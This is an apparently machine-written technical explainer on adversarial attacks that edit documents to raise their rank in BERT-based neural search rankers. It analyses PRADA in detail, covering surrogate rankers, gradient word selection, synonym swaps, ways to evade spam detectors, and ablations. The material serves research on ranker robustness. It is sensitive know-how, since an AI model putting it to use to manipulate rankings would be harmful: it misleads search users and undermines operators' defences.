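# How attacks on neural document rankers choose which words to change

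## The search problem: which words, which replacements, and what the attacker can see

A neural ranking model, or ranker, is a neural network that scores how well each document answers a search query and orders the documents by score. An adversarial attack edits a document so that it ranks higher for a query without answering it any better. Web spammers had the same aim when they stuffed pages with the words people searched for, until filters became good at catching it. Researchers now publish attacks that change only a few words, ideally so few that a human reader notices nothing. They say they do this so that operators can find such weaknesses before putting a ranker into service.

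In *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the attacker swaps words in a document for synonyms, watches the document's rank, and stays close to the original text. Many later attacks use the same setup. The ranker under attack is the target ranker, and the document the attacker wants to move up is the target document.

### Retrieval, then reranking

Running a neural network over every document in a large collection would take too long, so search systems usually work in two stages. A fast first search picks out candidates, often using BM25, a formula that scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, with more weight for rare words. A slower, better model then reorders the candidates.

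In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) described the setup that most of the attacks assume. They used BM25 to fetch 1,000 passages per search query, then joined the query and each passage into a single input of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They fed each input to the pretrained language model BERT, turned the output into a probability that the passage is relevant, and sorted the passages by that probability to get the final list. This kind of model is called a cross-encoder. It processes the query and document together, so every word of one can affect how the network represents every word of the other.

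The second stage requires one pass through the network per candidate, but it improves the ranking enough to justify the computation. On MS MARCO, a public collection of real search queries with passages that annotators marked as relevant, Nogueira and Cho's larger model scored 36.5 on MRR@10, against 16.7 for BM25 alone. (MRR@10 is the average across queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant result, or zero if that result falls below tenth place. Scores here are out of 100.) The gain is smaller outside the ranker's training domain. *In Defense of Cross-Encoders for Zero-Shot Retrieval* (2022) uses a different measure of the first ten results and reports an average of 0.441 for BM25 on eight other collections and 0.496 after reranking, though reranking made results worse on one of the eight. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) still uses the same design, with 100 candidates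 and the same cut at 512 tokens.

The ranker scores each candidate separately, so editing the target document changes only that document's score. Its new rank depends on how many competitors it passes. Text beyond the cutoff never enters the network, so editing it doesn't change the score. Wu and colleagues count an average of 1,129 words per MS MARCO document, so a 512-token cutoff drops more than half of a document of average length.

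The target document must also be on the short list already. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes attacks on the first stage as a separate line of work. Experiments on rerankers tend to keep the list fixed. In *One Word is Enough*, for example, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) replace the original document with the edited one and rerank the same candidates. This procedure doesn't check whether BM25 would still retrieve the edited document, which could plausibly drop off the list if a synonym replaced a query word.

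### The objective

Wu and colleagues named their task the word substitution ranking attack. Given a search query q, a target document d and a ranked list, the attacker looks for an edited document d′ such that

Rank(q, d′) < Rank(q, d), subject to Sim(d, d′) ≥ ε.

Rank is the position in the list, so smaller is better. Sim is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, computes from the two texts, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. Wu and colleagues also let the attack change at most m tokens and consider at most S synonyms for each word. They set m to 50 for documents and 20 for passages, which average 58 words.

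Later formulations handle the constraints differently. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) includes both the word limit and the similarity floor in its formula, and limits its own method, RL-MARA, and all competing methods to 25 words. The survey by Liu and colleagues has a softer version that adds a weighted similarity term to the objective, so a large enough climb in rank can offset a loss of similarity that a floor would forbid.

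The similarity condition is the main reason the problem is hard. Without it, old spam methods still work very well. When Wu and colleagues overwrote a stretch of each MS MARCO passage with query words, 99.5% of the passages rose in the ranking, compared with 91.4% for PRADA.

### Why nobody can try everything

Suppose the attacker has already chosen 50 positions and has ten acceptable synonyms for each. Counting the option of leaving each word unchanged, there are 11⁵⁰ possible documents, or about 10⁵². Scoring them all at a billion per second would take more than 10³⁵ years. The full search space is larger because the attacker must also choose the positions, and a 500-word document offers about 10⁶⁹ ways to pick 50 of them. Liu and colleagues describe a "combinatorial explosion" for RL-MARA, whose edits can be words, phrases or whole sentences.

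In a cross-encoder, words do not contribute to the score separately. A synonym that helps in the original text may do nothing, or hurt, once its neighbours have changed. If the contributions were separate, the attacker could test each synonym at each position individually, which takes 500 tests, and combine the best ones. Every practical method instead relies on the interactions being mild enough for a few dozen or a few hundred trials to find a good document among the 10⁵² possibilities. Such a search cannot guarantee that there isn't a much better document.

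### Where, what, and how to test

A method that searches only a small fraction of the possible edits needs rules for where to edit, what to put there, and how to test whether the edit helped.

An attacker can edit the start of the document or choose words by an importance score, which estimates how strongly changing a word would affect the ranking. The replacement can be a synonym from a fixed list, a word from the search query, or a sentence that a language model writes. To test an edit, the attacker can use the ranker's score or only the document's rank, and needs a rule for which edits to keep. A common rule is greedy acceptance, which means trying edits one at a time and keeping each only if it improves the result so far. PRADA, for instance, uses gradients to choose positions and preferred synonyms, and keeps a swap only if the target ranker then places the document higher.

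The experiments by Karmakar and colleagues separate the choice of new word from the choice of where to put it. All their variants use the same new word, the one whose vector lies closest to the average of the query's word vectors. One variant inserts it at the start of the document. Another uses it to replace the most similar word in the document. A third uses gradients to list 20 promising positions, tries an insertion at each, and keeps the one with the highest score.

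It is useful to check which of these choices a new attack changed. If a paper changes all of them at once and reports a higher success rate, the comparison doesn't show which changes produced the improvement.

### What the attacker can see

Wu and colleagues distinguish levels of access to the target ranker. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the ranker's parameters and can compute gradients, which give the direction and rate at which a ranking loss would change if a word's vector moved slightly. One gradient computation gives a number for every word in the document, which makes gradients convenient for choosing which positions to change. In a score-based attack, the attacker has no parameters but sees the relevance score of each candidate. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only rank positions, often only for the top of the list, as with a commercial search engine.

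Without scores, an attacker can discard edits that bring a document close to moving up. For example, a target document might stand at rank 60 with a score of 0.412, just below a document with a score of 0.431. If an edit lifts the target to 0.430, a score-based attacker sees that the gap has nearly closed and keeps the edit. A decision-based attacker using greedy acceptance sees no change in rank and rejects it, even though another small increase in score would have moved the document up.

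Experimenters also choose how much access an attack gets, sometimes for practical reasons. Wu and colleagues built PRADA for the decision-based case, but Karmakar and colleagues ran it with full access to the ranker's parameters because they lacked the computing power to train a surrogate. Their own gradient-guided variant had the same access, so the comparison is fair, but their results for PRADA are little evidence of how it would perform against a closed system.

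### What a surrogate ranker is for

A surrogate ranker is a model that the attacker trains to imitate the target ranker. The attacker sends ordinary search queries to the target, collects the ranked lists, and trains the surrogate to rank the same documents highest. The attacker then gets gradients and scores from the surrogate, and hopes that edits that work on it also work on the target, a property researchers call transfer.

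*Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attacked documents for whole groups of related search queries, using a surrogate model as a copy of the target ranker. On MS MARCO, the surrogate scored 35.40 on MRR@10 and the target scored 38.61. Word substitution through the surrogate raised documents by 27.8 positions on average, compared with 28.4 for the white-box version, so on the face of it, having access to the target instead of an imperfect copy hardly matters.

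That reading is too generous, because the white-box run made the surrogate itself the target, so the two averages come from attacks on different rankers. Both rankers were also BERT models, which is close to the best match an attacker could have. Close MRR@10 values also do not show that two rankers order documents similarly around rank 60, because the measure ignores everything below rank 10. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) argues that surrogate-based attacks become less effective when the surrogate and target differ in architecture or training data. The 2023 result is consistent with that claim, since it covers only a closely matched pair.

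### Two budgets

The edit budget is the maximum number of words an attack may change in the document. The call budget is the number of model calls it may make, where a model call is one request to the target ranker that returns a ranked list. (Most papers call this a query too, the same word they use for what a user types.)

The limits on edits and calls serve different purposes. Limiting edits helps keep the changes hard to notice. Calls cost money and take time, and Bigdeli and colleagues point out that rate limits and access restrictions can make a long series of them infeasible. Frequent calls might also arouse suspicion, which Liu and colleagues give as a reason for training RL-MARA against a surrogate.

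An attack that makes few edits can still require many tests. The gradient-guided variant of the one-word attack inserts a single word but scores 20 versions of the document to decide where. Testing ten synonyms at each of 50 positions on the target ranker takes 500 calls, though the finished document contains at most 50 changes. Using a surrogate shifts the calls to an earlier stage. Wu and colleagues collected a ranked list for each of the thousands of MS MARCO test queries before making any edits, though they could then use the same surrogate for every document they attacked. A paper that reports only the calls made during the attack omits these earlier calls.

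### Measuring success

Success rate is the share of attacked documents that rise by at least one position. Mean rank gain, which several papers call Boost, is the average number of positions gained. Top-10 rate is the share of attacked documents that end in the first ten positions.

These can disagree badly. Take ten documents, all at rank 60, and two invented attacks:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rank gain | Top-10 rate |
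|---|---|---|---|
| A: all ten rise from 60 to 59 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| B: five rise from 60 to 8, five stay at 60 | 50% | 26 | 50% |

A has a much higher success rate, though no user of the search engine would ever notice its effect. Each of its moves from rank 60 to 59 counts as a full success, the same as PRADA's move of a real document from 60 to 35, which Wu and colleagues show. Their headline comparison reports a success rate of 96.7% on MS MARCO documents without a mean rank gain, so the successful documents could have climbed many places or very few.

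Mean rank gain can also mislead, because it depends on where documents start. When Liu and colleagues ran PRADA against a BERT ranker in the RL-MARA experiments, they attacked documents from the bottom of the top 100 and, separately, documents that began between ranks 30 and 60. In the bottom group, 78.9% rose, by 55.9 positions on average, but only 9.6% reached the top ten. The higher group had less far to climb, so its mean gain was only 26.1 positions, yet 69.3% reached the top ten. Mean gains are comparable only between attacks that start from similar ranks. The survey by Liu and colleagues also lists a measure that divides the gain by the starting rank, which gives 42% for a move from 60 to 35 and under 2% for a move from 60 to 59.

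Semantic similarity and the share of words changed are two more measures of how well the attack hides. Semantic similarity usually means the cosine similarity of sentence-encoder vectors, and Wu and colleagues' objective sets a floor on this quantity. A score in the high eighties doesn't show that a reader would miss the edits. The MS MARCO documents that Wu and colleagues stuffed with query words still scored 87.9% for similarity to the originals, against 95.2% for PRADA's. Human judges took 85% of a sample of PRADA's documents for untouched text, nearly as many as for the real originals, but only 6% of the stuffed ones.

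## PRADA: gradients, shifted word vectors and synonyms

In PRADA, Wu and colleagues use the gradients of a surrogate ranker to decide which words to change and which synonyms to try. The attack has these stages:

1. Train a surrogate ranker on lists that the target ranker returns.
2. Give every token of the target document an importance score, and take the m tokens with the highest scores.
3. Shift the vectors of those m tokens in the direction that raises the document's score on the surrogate.
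4. For each of the m tokens, find the allowed synonym closest to the shifted vector, put it into the document, and keep it if the target ranker then places the document higher.

### Training the surrogate

The "PR" in PRADA stands for pseudo-relevance. Pseudo-relevance feedback is an older technique in which a search system assumes its own top results are relevant and learns from them, without needing labeled data. Wu and colleagues make the same assumption about the target ranker's top results.

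For each MS MARCO test query, they took the target ranker's ordering of 100 candidates, labelled the top document relevant and labelled the other 99 irrelevant. (The method allows any number of relevant documents. They chose one because MS MARCO queries rarely have more.) The surrogate starts as an ordinary pretrained BERT, and training minimises the average over search queries of

max(0, β − f(q, top) + f(q, other)),

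where f is the surrogate's score and β is a margin, usually 1. This is a pairwise hinge loss. It is zero once the top document outscores the other one by at least β, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. The published formula puts all 99 other documents into f at once and doesn't define the score of a set. Comparing the top document with each of the others in turn is the natural reading.

The attacker needs the surrogate to copy the target ranker, including its mistakes. If the target ranker puts an irrelevant page first, the surrogate learns to put it first too.

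The labels also omit much of the target ranker's ordering. The documents at ranks 2 and 100 both count as irrelevant, so training never shows the surrogate which of them the target preferred. Wu and colleagues attack documents at ranks 11 to 100, and the loss doesn't require the surrogate to order these as the target does. The surrogate may still learn something useful about that range, because whatever lifts a document to first place probably also helps further down.

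The 2023 journal version of the paper compares the surrogate ranker with the target. The surrogate's MRR@10 was 0.347 on documents and 0.331 on passages, compared with 0.381 and 0.344 for the target. Wu and colleagues conclude that their training is sufficient for the surrogate to mimic the target. These scores only weakly support that conclusion, because MRR@10 measures each ranker against the annotators' labels, not against the other ranker. Two rankers could get the same score while succeeding on different search queries. Correlating their orderings of the same list would have been a more direct test.

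### A loss that has a gradient

The attacker wants the lowest possible rank, but rank moves in whole steps. A tiny shift in a word's vector almost always leaves it unchanged, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Wu and colleagues borrow a way around this from image search. In *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020), the goal of moving an image up becomes a series of inequalities, one for each competitor it should beat, and each inequality becomes a hinge term. PRADA's version is

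L(p) = Σ max(0, β − f(q, d + p) + f(q, c)),

where the sum runs over every other document c in the ranked list, and d + p is the target document with its word vectors shifted by p. A term is zero when the surrogate scores the target document at least β above that competitor.

One might expect this sum to steer the document past particular competitors. In fact the competitors hardly matter. Because p leaves every f(q, c) alone, each competitor with a positive term contributes the same gradient, which is minus the gradient of the target document's own score. The rest contribute nothing. If n competitors have positive terms, then

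gradient of L = −n × gradient of f(q, d + p).

The direction that lowers the loss fastest is therefore the one that raises the surrogate's score for the target document fastest. The competitors affect only the multiplier n. If the surrogate's scores are probabilities and β is 1, practically every term stays positive, so n is the number of competitors. An attacker could leave the competitors out and follow the gradient of the surrogate's score, losing only the scaling. The exception is a document that the surrogate already scores above every competitor by the full margin. The gradient of the loss is then zero, so PRADA can't use it to choose words.

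### Choosing the tokens

BERT turns each token into a vector before it does anything else. (In BERT-base, the version Wu and colleagues use, the vector has 768 numbers.) For a token h with vector e, PRADA's importance score is

I(h) = ‖∂L/∂e‖²,

the squared length of the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. In two dimensions, a token with gradient (1, −2) scores 1 + 4 = 5, and a token with gradient (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5. The factor n from the loss multiplies every token's score by the same n², so it doesn't affect their order.

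Computing these scores on the surrogate requires no calls to the target model. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers that deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence drops. This takes one request per word before the first edit. It would also tell an attacker who sees only rank positions little, because most single deletions probably wouldn't move the document and so wouldn't show which words matter more.

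PRADA selects the m tokens with the highest importance scores (50 for documents, 20 for passages). These scores don't depend on the available replacements. A large gradient means that the surrogate's score would change quickly if the token's vector moved in the right direction, but the token's synonyms may all lie in other directions.

The ranking also includes function words. Jin and colleagues drop words such as "the" and "when" from their list after scoring, because replacing them tends to break the grammar. Wu and colleagues describe no such filter for PRADA. In the one attacked document they print, the attack changes "it" to "he" at the start of a sentence about Japan's constitution.

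### Moving the vectors

The attacker can't make a word slightly different, but can move its vector by any amount. PRADA does this with a variant of projected gradient descent, a standard method for attacking image classifiers. It computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the vectors of the m chosen tokens, updates them by

vectors ← vectors − α g / ‖g‖²,

and repeats with a fresh gradient. Wu and colleagues use a step size α of 45 and three iterations.

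For a small example, take the word "useful" with its vector at (1, 0), and suppose the gradient there is (1, −2). The squared length is 5. With α = 2, one update gives

(1, 0) − 2 × (1, −2) / 5 = (0.6, 0.8).

If the gradient were twice as long, (2, −4), its squared length would be 20 and the word would move only half as far, to (0.8, 0.4). The more common normalisation divides by the length of the gradient, which makes every step equally long. Dividing by the squared length makes the steps longer where the gradient is smaller, which is where the surrogate's score is less sensitive to changes in the vectors. Both versions of the paper print the square. A reader therefore can't use the step size of 45 alone to work out how far the vectors moved, because the distance also depends on the length of the gradient.

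The "projected" in the method's name refers to a step that PRADA leaves out. In the usual version, after each update the attacker pulls the result back to within a fixed distance of the starting point. *QAIR* (2021), an attack on image search, has this step in its update rule:

x ← CLIP(x + α · sign(g)).

Here x is the attacked image, g is an estimated gradient, and CLIP keeps x within ε of the original image. With images, this limit keeps the change invisible because the attack outputs the altered pixels directly.

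Wu and colleagues removed the clipping because they found that it restricted the perturbation and gave poor results. Readers never see the shifted vectors, which PRADA uses only to choose between real words. But without clipping, nothing in this stage keeps the meaning close to the original. The vector for "useful" can end up far from any word, and the only real constraint is the later choice among synonyms.

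The pseudocode also has no step that checks the objective's minimum similarity, ε, and neither version of the paper gives a value for ε. Wu and colleagues rely on the synonym list to meet this minimum.

### Which synonyms are allowed

Before PRADA, some attacks on text shifted a word's vector and then replaced the word with whichever vocabulary word was nearest to the shifted vector. Wu and colleagues note that this tends to produce incoherent text. They allow only replacements from a list of synonyms drawn from a second set of word vectors.

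Ordinary word vectors would be a poor source of synonyms because training places words close together when they occur in similar contexts, and antonyms share contexts as readily as synonyms do. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west".

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, repaired this by taking finished vectors and moving them to agree with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. They define the distance between two words as one minus the cosine of their vectors, and minimise the sum of these penalties:

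- for each antonym pair, max(0, 1 − distance), which pushes the two words apart until their vectors are at right angles
- for each synonym pair, the distance itself, which pulls the two words together
- for each pair of close neighbours in the original vectors, any increase in their distance, which preserves what the vectors had learned from text

The whole procedure takes under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

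Some words that are close to each other after counter-fitting are not synonyms, although Wu and colleagues describe the result as a space in which only synonyms are close. The nearest neighbours of "British", for example, are "Brits", "London", "BBC", "UK" and "Britain". The lists that Mrkšić and colleagues used contain 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. These pairs cover at most 63,656 words, so at least 12,771 have no listed synonym, and their neighbours are determined mostly by the original vectors. The vocabulary consists of the most frequent words in film and television subtitles, so technical terms on a web page may be missing. PRADA's description includes no fallback for words without a counter-fitted vector.

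The paper's printed excerpt from an attacked document shows the effect. Of its eight swaps, two are what most people would call synonyms ("today" to "currently" and "useful" to "helpful"). The others include "constitutional" to "constitution", "Canada" to "Canadian" and "have" to "has". TextFooler draws on the same kind of vectors but, unlike PRADA, keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word, which should rule out the swaps for "constitutional" and "Canada".

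### What a floor of 0.5 lets through

For each chosen word, PRADA keeps up to S synonyms whose counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the word's own vector. Wu and colleagues don't report the value of S. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while counter-fitting aims for 0 degrees between synonyms and 90 between antonyms.

Experiments with TextFooler give some idea of how good such synonyms are. Jin and colleagues describe the attack with a minimum similarity of 0.7 and up to 50 candidates per word. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues ran it with a minimum of 0.5, the same as PRADA's. They showed crowd workers 100 of the resulting swaps with the surrounding words and asked whether each swap preserved the meaning. 24% of the swaps scored above "somewhat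 agree", and 22% did when workers saw just the two words.

TextFooler got that result despite filtering candidates by part of speech and requiring a minimum similarity for the whole text, so PRADA's synonyms could be worse. They could also be better if S is small, because PRADA would then choose from only the closest few candidates. Without the value of S, we can't tell which.

A low minimum similarity for synonyms matters more than it would if the attack chose among them at random. Hauser and colleagues observe that the attacks they studied tend to favour replacements with low similarity to the original word. PRADA may well do the same, since it picks from its list by the direction of the shifted vector and gives no priority to the closest synonym.

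*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) also found that TextFooler's changes did not preserve meaning well enough. People rated them 3.28 out of 5 on average, below the study's minimum of 4. Hauser and colleagues report that the study proposed a minimum similarity of 0.90 between a word and its replacement. They consider this too strict, because their judges accepted some swaps below that level. A sensible minimum probably lies between 0.5 and 0.9, but raising it leaves fewer words to try, and none at all for some positions.

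PRADA's own judges gave more favorable ratings, averaging 1.37 out of 2 for keeping the original meaning, but they compared whole documents. Hauser and colleagues argue that people who compare two long texts differing in a few words won't bother with the details, and therefore tend to agree that the texts mean the same. An attacker who only needs to get past a casual reader can use swaps that fail when someone looks at them one by one.

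### From a shifted vector back to a word

BERT often splits a rare word into fragments, so "handiest" might become "hand" and "iest". Each fragment has its own gradient and importance score, but a thesaurus has no entry for "iest". When a fragment is among the m chosen tokens, PRADA searches before and after it to recover the whole word, then looks up that word's synonyms. If two of the 50 chosen tokens are fragments of the same word, the attack has fewer than 50 different words to work on.

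PRADA then finds each synonym's vector in the surrogate's own space, where it can be compared with the shifted vector. If BERT represents the synonym as a single token, PRADA uses that token's vector. Otherwise, it averages the vectors of the synonym's fragments. PRADA uses this average only for the comparison, because the ranker processes the fragments as separate tokens once the synonym is in the document.

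The allowed synonym with the highest cosine to the shifted vector is the one to try. This is the synonym projection. Suppose "useful" has moved from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), as in the example above, and its allowed synonyms are "helpful" at (0.8, 0.5) and "handy" at (1, −0.2). Both have already passed the 0.5 floor in the counter-fitted space. For "helpful" the cosine is

(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.943 × 1) = 0.88 / 0.943 = 0.93,

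where 0.943 is the length of the "helpful" vector and 1 is the length of the shifted one. For "handy" it is 0.44 / 1.02 = 0.43. PRADA puts "helpful" into the document and asks the target ranker for the new rank.

A rule that used the original position of "useful" would have chosen "handy". So would a rule that clipped the shift tightly, as this table shows:

| Candidate | Cosine with the original (1, 0) | Cosine after a shift clipped to length 0.1 | Cosine with the full shift (0.6, 0.8) |
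|---|---|---|---|
| "helpful" | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| "handy" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.43 |

This may explain why clipping did badly in the experiments. If the allowed shift is small, the shifted vector stays close to the original word's vector, and PRADA picks the nearest synonym whatever the gradient was. If the shift is very large, the original position hardly matters, and PRADA picks the synonym whose vector is closest in direction to the shift.

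The gradient also gives a direct estimate of how each swap would change the loss. Replacing "useful" with "helpful" moves the vector by (−0.2, 0.5). Multiplying this by the gradient (1, −2), coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results gives −1.2, a predicted fall in the loss. For "handy" the move is (0, −0.2) and the result is +0.4, a predicted rise. Here the estimate agrees with the projection, but the two can differ because cosine ignores a vector's length and the estimate doesn't. The estimate is reliable only for small moves, so it can be wrong for word swaps, which are larger.

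### An inconsistent selection rule

In the 2022 preprint, Wu and colleagues describe the choice of synonym in three inconsistent ways. In the text, they first compute the cosine between each synonym and the shifted vector, but in the next sentence they select the synonym with the highest cosine to the original word. In the pseudocode, they compare the synonym's vector in the surrogate's space with the original word's counter-fitted vector. That line can't run as printed, because a cosine needs two vectors of equal length, and BERT-base vectors have 768 numbers while the counter-fitted vectors have 300.

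The journal version repeats all of this except for one phrase in the overview. Wu and colleagues now say that they replace words "based on their perturbed vectors and synonyms", whereas the preprint mentioned only synonyms, so they very likely meant the shifted vector. If the choice depended only on the original word, the third stage would not affect the finished document, and swapping its gradient shifts for random ones could not change the results. But when they tried that, the success rate on documents fell slightly, from 96.7% to 94.7%.

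In the worked example, a reimplementation of PRADA would try "helpful" if it used the shifted vector as the reference, but "handy" if it used the original word. With the original word as the reference, the gradient affects only which position is changed, not which replacement is chosen.

### Accepting or rejecting the swap

PRADA goes through the m tokens in order of importance, calling the model once after each swap to check the rank. It accepts swaps greedily, and each accepted swap stays in the document while PRADA tests the next.

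The surrogate's predictions are least reliable at this point. The third stage shifts all 50 word vectors together, so after the first update, each shift is calculated for a document in which the other 49 words have also moved. The fourth stage swaps the words one at a time. When "helpful" goes in, most of the other words are still the original ones, and those already replaced have the vectors of actual synonyms, which may be far from the shifted vectors. PRADA never recomputes the gradient after an accepted swap. The check against the target ranker catches the resulting mistakes, as well as those caused by the surrogate being an imperfect copy.

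PRADA seems to replace only about 15 of its 50 candidates. It changed 4.0% of the words in the test documents, compared with 13.0% for a method that always replaces 50 words. The other candidates presumably failed to improve the rank, had no allowed synonym, or belonged to a word already on the list.

Since PRADA tries one synonym per token, it makes at most 50 model calls per document during the attack, against up to 50 × S if it tried them all. This saving is the practical reason to use the shifted vectors, provided that they pick better synonyms than chance would. On the document collection, Wu and colleagues attacked nine documents for each of 200 search queries, which allows up to 90,000 calls in addition to those used to train the surrogate. In the journal version, they list the amount of computation as a limitation because the attacker has to run the procedure again for every document.

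## Which of PRADA's steps produces the rank gains

Wu and colleagues tested PRADA in 2022 on a BERT-base ranker they had fine-tuned on MS MARCO. They attacked nine texts for each of 200 search queries, or 1,800 texts per collection. For each query, they chose one text at random from each group of ten ranks, from ranks 11–20 to ranks 91–100.

PRADA raised 96.7% of the documents while changing 4.0% of their words, and 91.4% of the passages while changing 7.8%. The experiments don't include mean rank gains, so they can show which steps help a document rise at all, but not which steps make it rise far.

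### Baselines without a rank check

Eight of the ten baselines choose 50 words (20 for passages) by a simple rule and replace every one of them, either with a random word or with its nearest neighbour in GloVe. Two of the rules take the first or the last words. Another uses tf-idf, which favours words that are frequent in the document but rare in the collection. The last uses TextRank, which scores words by their links to other words in the text, much as PageRank scores web pages. The success rates on documents were:

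| Words replaced | With random words | With nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 65.9% | 41.9% |
| Last 50 | 10.7% | 8.2% |
| Highest tf-idf | 48.1% | 43.8% |
| Highest TextRank | 55.4% | 37.5% |

Random words did better than near neighbours under every rule. On passages, near neighbours did better, and none of the eight methods got above 22.7%. Edits to the last 50 words did poorly, but they may fall past BERT's cutoff, so this result doesn't prove that a document's opening carries more weight.

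PRADA easily beats all eight baselines, but it differs from them in too many ways for the comparison to show which step produces the gains. It chooses words differently, replaces them differently, and tests each swap on the target ranker before keeping it. The baselines make all their replacements without testing them. An attacker who made several random versions of a document and kept the one with the best rank would also beat 65.9%, without using any gradients.

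The other two baselines are old spam methods. Overwriting a stretch of text with sentences from higher-ranked documents raised the rank of 70.9% of documents and 59.9% of passages. Overwriting it with query words raised 93.1% of documents and 99.5% of passages. In their survey, Liu and colleagues put PRADA's advantage over this second method, web spamming, at 3.9%. That figure is the relative difference between 96.7% and 93.1%, a gap of 3.6 percentage points, and it covers only documents. On passages, PRADA did worse than web spamming by 8.1 points.

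PRADA has a much clearer advantage in avoiding detection. An existing spam detector flagged 7.1% to 19.2% of PRADA's documents, depending on the threshold, and 81.0% to 99.4% of those stuffed with query words. Wu and colleagues don't report how many unedited documents the detector flagged, so it might have flagged some of PRADA's documents even without the edits.

### One good swap is enough

PRADA tests each swap on the original document until it accepts one, and after that the rank can't get worse. So an attack succeeds exactly when at least one of up to 50 single-word swaps improves the document's rank on its own.

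The success rate does not measure anything PRADA does after the first accepted swap, though the later swaps may produce most of the positions gained.

### Removing one step at a time

To find out what each step contributes, Wu and colleagues ran versions of PRADA with steps removed or randomised. Their success rates were:

| Version | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Full PRADA | 96.7% | 91.4% |
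| Random vector shifts instead of gradient steps | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| Random choice of words to change | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Nearest word to the shifted vector, no synonym list or rank check | 39.6% | 47.8% |
| The same, with random shifts | 5.8% | 10.6% |

The random shifts lowered the success rate by two points on documents and about one on passages, and neither drop was statistically significant. This is weak evidence for the gradient steps, the most elaborate part of the method, but it doesn't show that they do nothing. Failures rose from about 59 to about 95 out of 1,800 documents, and a success rate so close to 100% leaves little room for improvement. The result also depends on the size of the random shifts, which isn't reported. If they were small, this version would mostly have picked the synonym closest to the original word, which is itself a sensible rule.

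Choosing the words at random weakened the attack more, and here the drops were significant on both collections. Jin and colleagues found a much bigger effect when they made the same change to TextFooler. With the share of changed words held constant, random choice raised the classifiers' accuracy after the attack by more than 45%. The attacks' different goals probably explain much of the gap. TextFooler has to change a classifier's answer, which can take several swaps combined, whereas PRADA needs one swap that moves the document up one place.

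Removing the replacement stage lowered performance on documents by 57 points. This supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that greedy replacement with synonyms helps, but this version removes both the synonym list and the rank check, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The paper doesn't test synonyms without a rank check or unrestricted words with one, which would separate the two effects. The rank check probably accounts for most of the gap, since it can reject a harmful word whether or not the word is a synonym.

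The number of edits doesn't explain the gap. The version without the replacement stage changed 4.5% of the words, slightly more than full PRADA. That is oddly low, because this version supposedly replaces all 50 chosen words, and the baselines that do so change 13.0%. Perhaps the word nearest to the shifted vector was often the original word, in which case only about a third of the replacements changed the text.

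The last two rows of the table give the best evidence that the gradients point towards useful words. The two versions differ only in how they shift the vectors, and neither has a rank check to correct bad choices. Gradient steps raised the rank of 39.6% of documents, compared with 5.8% for random shifts. Most of this advantage in success rate disappears once the attacker can test each swap on the target ranker.

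The 5.8% is also far below the 65.9% for random replacement of the first 50 words. This is probably because the importance scores identify words the ranker relies on, so careless changes to them nearly always hurt the document's rank.

### Fifty tries at low odds

A simple calculation shows how much repeated trying can achieve. It is an illustration and not a model of the real attack. Suppose each of 50 swaps has the same chance p of raising the document, independently of the others. The success rate is then

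1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

These are the chances that would produce the three highest success rates on documents:

| Chance per swap, rounded | Success rate | Version with this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 96.7% | Full PRADA |
| 5.7% | 94.7% | Random vector shifts |
| 3.9% | 86.1% | Random choice of words |

In this calculation, the attack succeeds on almost 95% of documents even when 94 out of every 100 swaps fail. Swaps in full PRADA are 1.7 times as likely to help as swaps at random positions, but the success rates differ by only 11 percentage points.

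Wu and colleagues think the success rate is lower on passages because a short text may offer too few good words to change. The calculation suggests that PRADA's limit of 20 swaps per passage also lowers it. Reaching 91.4% in 20 tries takes an 11.5% chance of success per swap, which is higher than for documents. Individual swaps may well work better in passages, where each word is a larger part of the text.

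They also varied m, the number of words PRADA may try, from 10 to 60 on documents. As m increased, PRADA succeeded more often, but it changed more words and the documents became less similar to the originals. It outperformed query-word stuffing at every setting. Almost any method that discards its failed attempts would succeed more often with more tries, even if it chose words at random, so we can't infer from this result whether the importance scores put the best words first.

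In practice, swaps clearly don't all have the same chance of being kept. PRADA keeps about 15 of its 50 candidates, or 30%, and if every swap had that chance, the formula would give a success rate of practically 100%. Documents must differ a lot, with PRADA keeping many swaps in many of them and none in a few.

### Where the failures are

Nearly all the failures were among documents that started in the highest or lowest range of ranks tested. Success was 84.5% for documents from ranks 11 to 20 and 87.5% for ranks 91 to 100. With 200 documents in each range, that makes 31 and 25 failures. The overall success rate of 96.7% means about 59 failures in total, which leaves about three among the 1,400 documents in between.

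For documents from ranks 21 to 90, then, the success rate was about 99.8%, so no improvement to the attack could have raised it noticeably. Even doubling the number of positions these documents gained would barely have changed the main result.

Documents near the top are harder to move, which makes sense because their competitors also have high scores. The low success rate at the bottom is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues suggest that these documents may be too irrelevant to promote. But by the same arithmetic, success at ranks 81 to 90 was at least about 98%, and relevance is unlikely to drop sharply between ranks 90 and 91, so the cause remains unclear.

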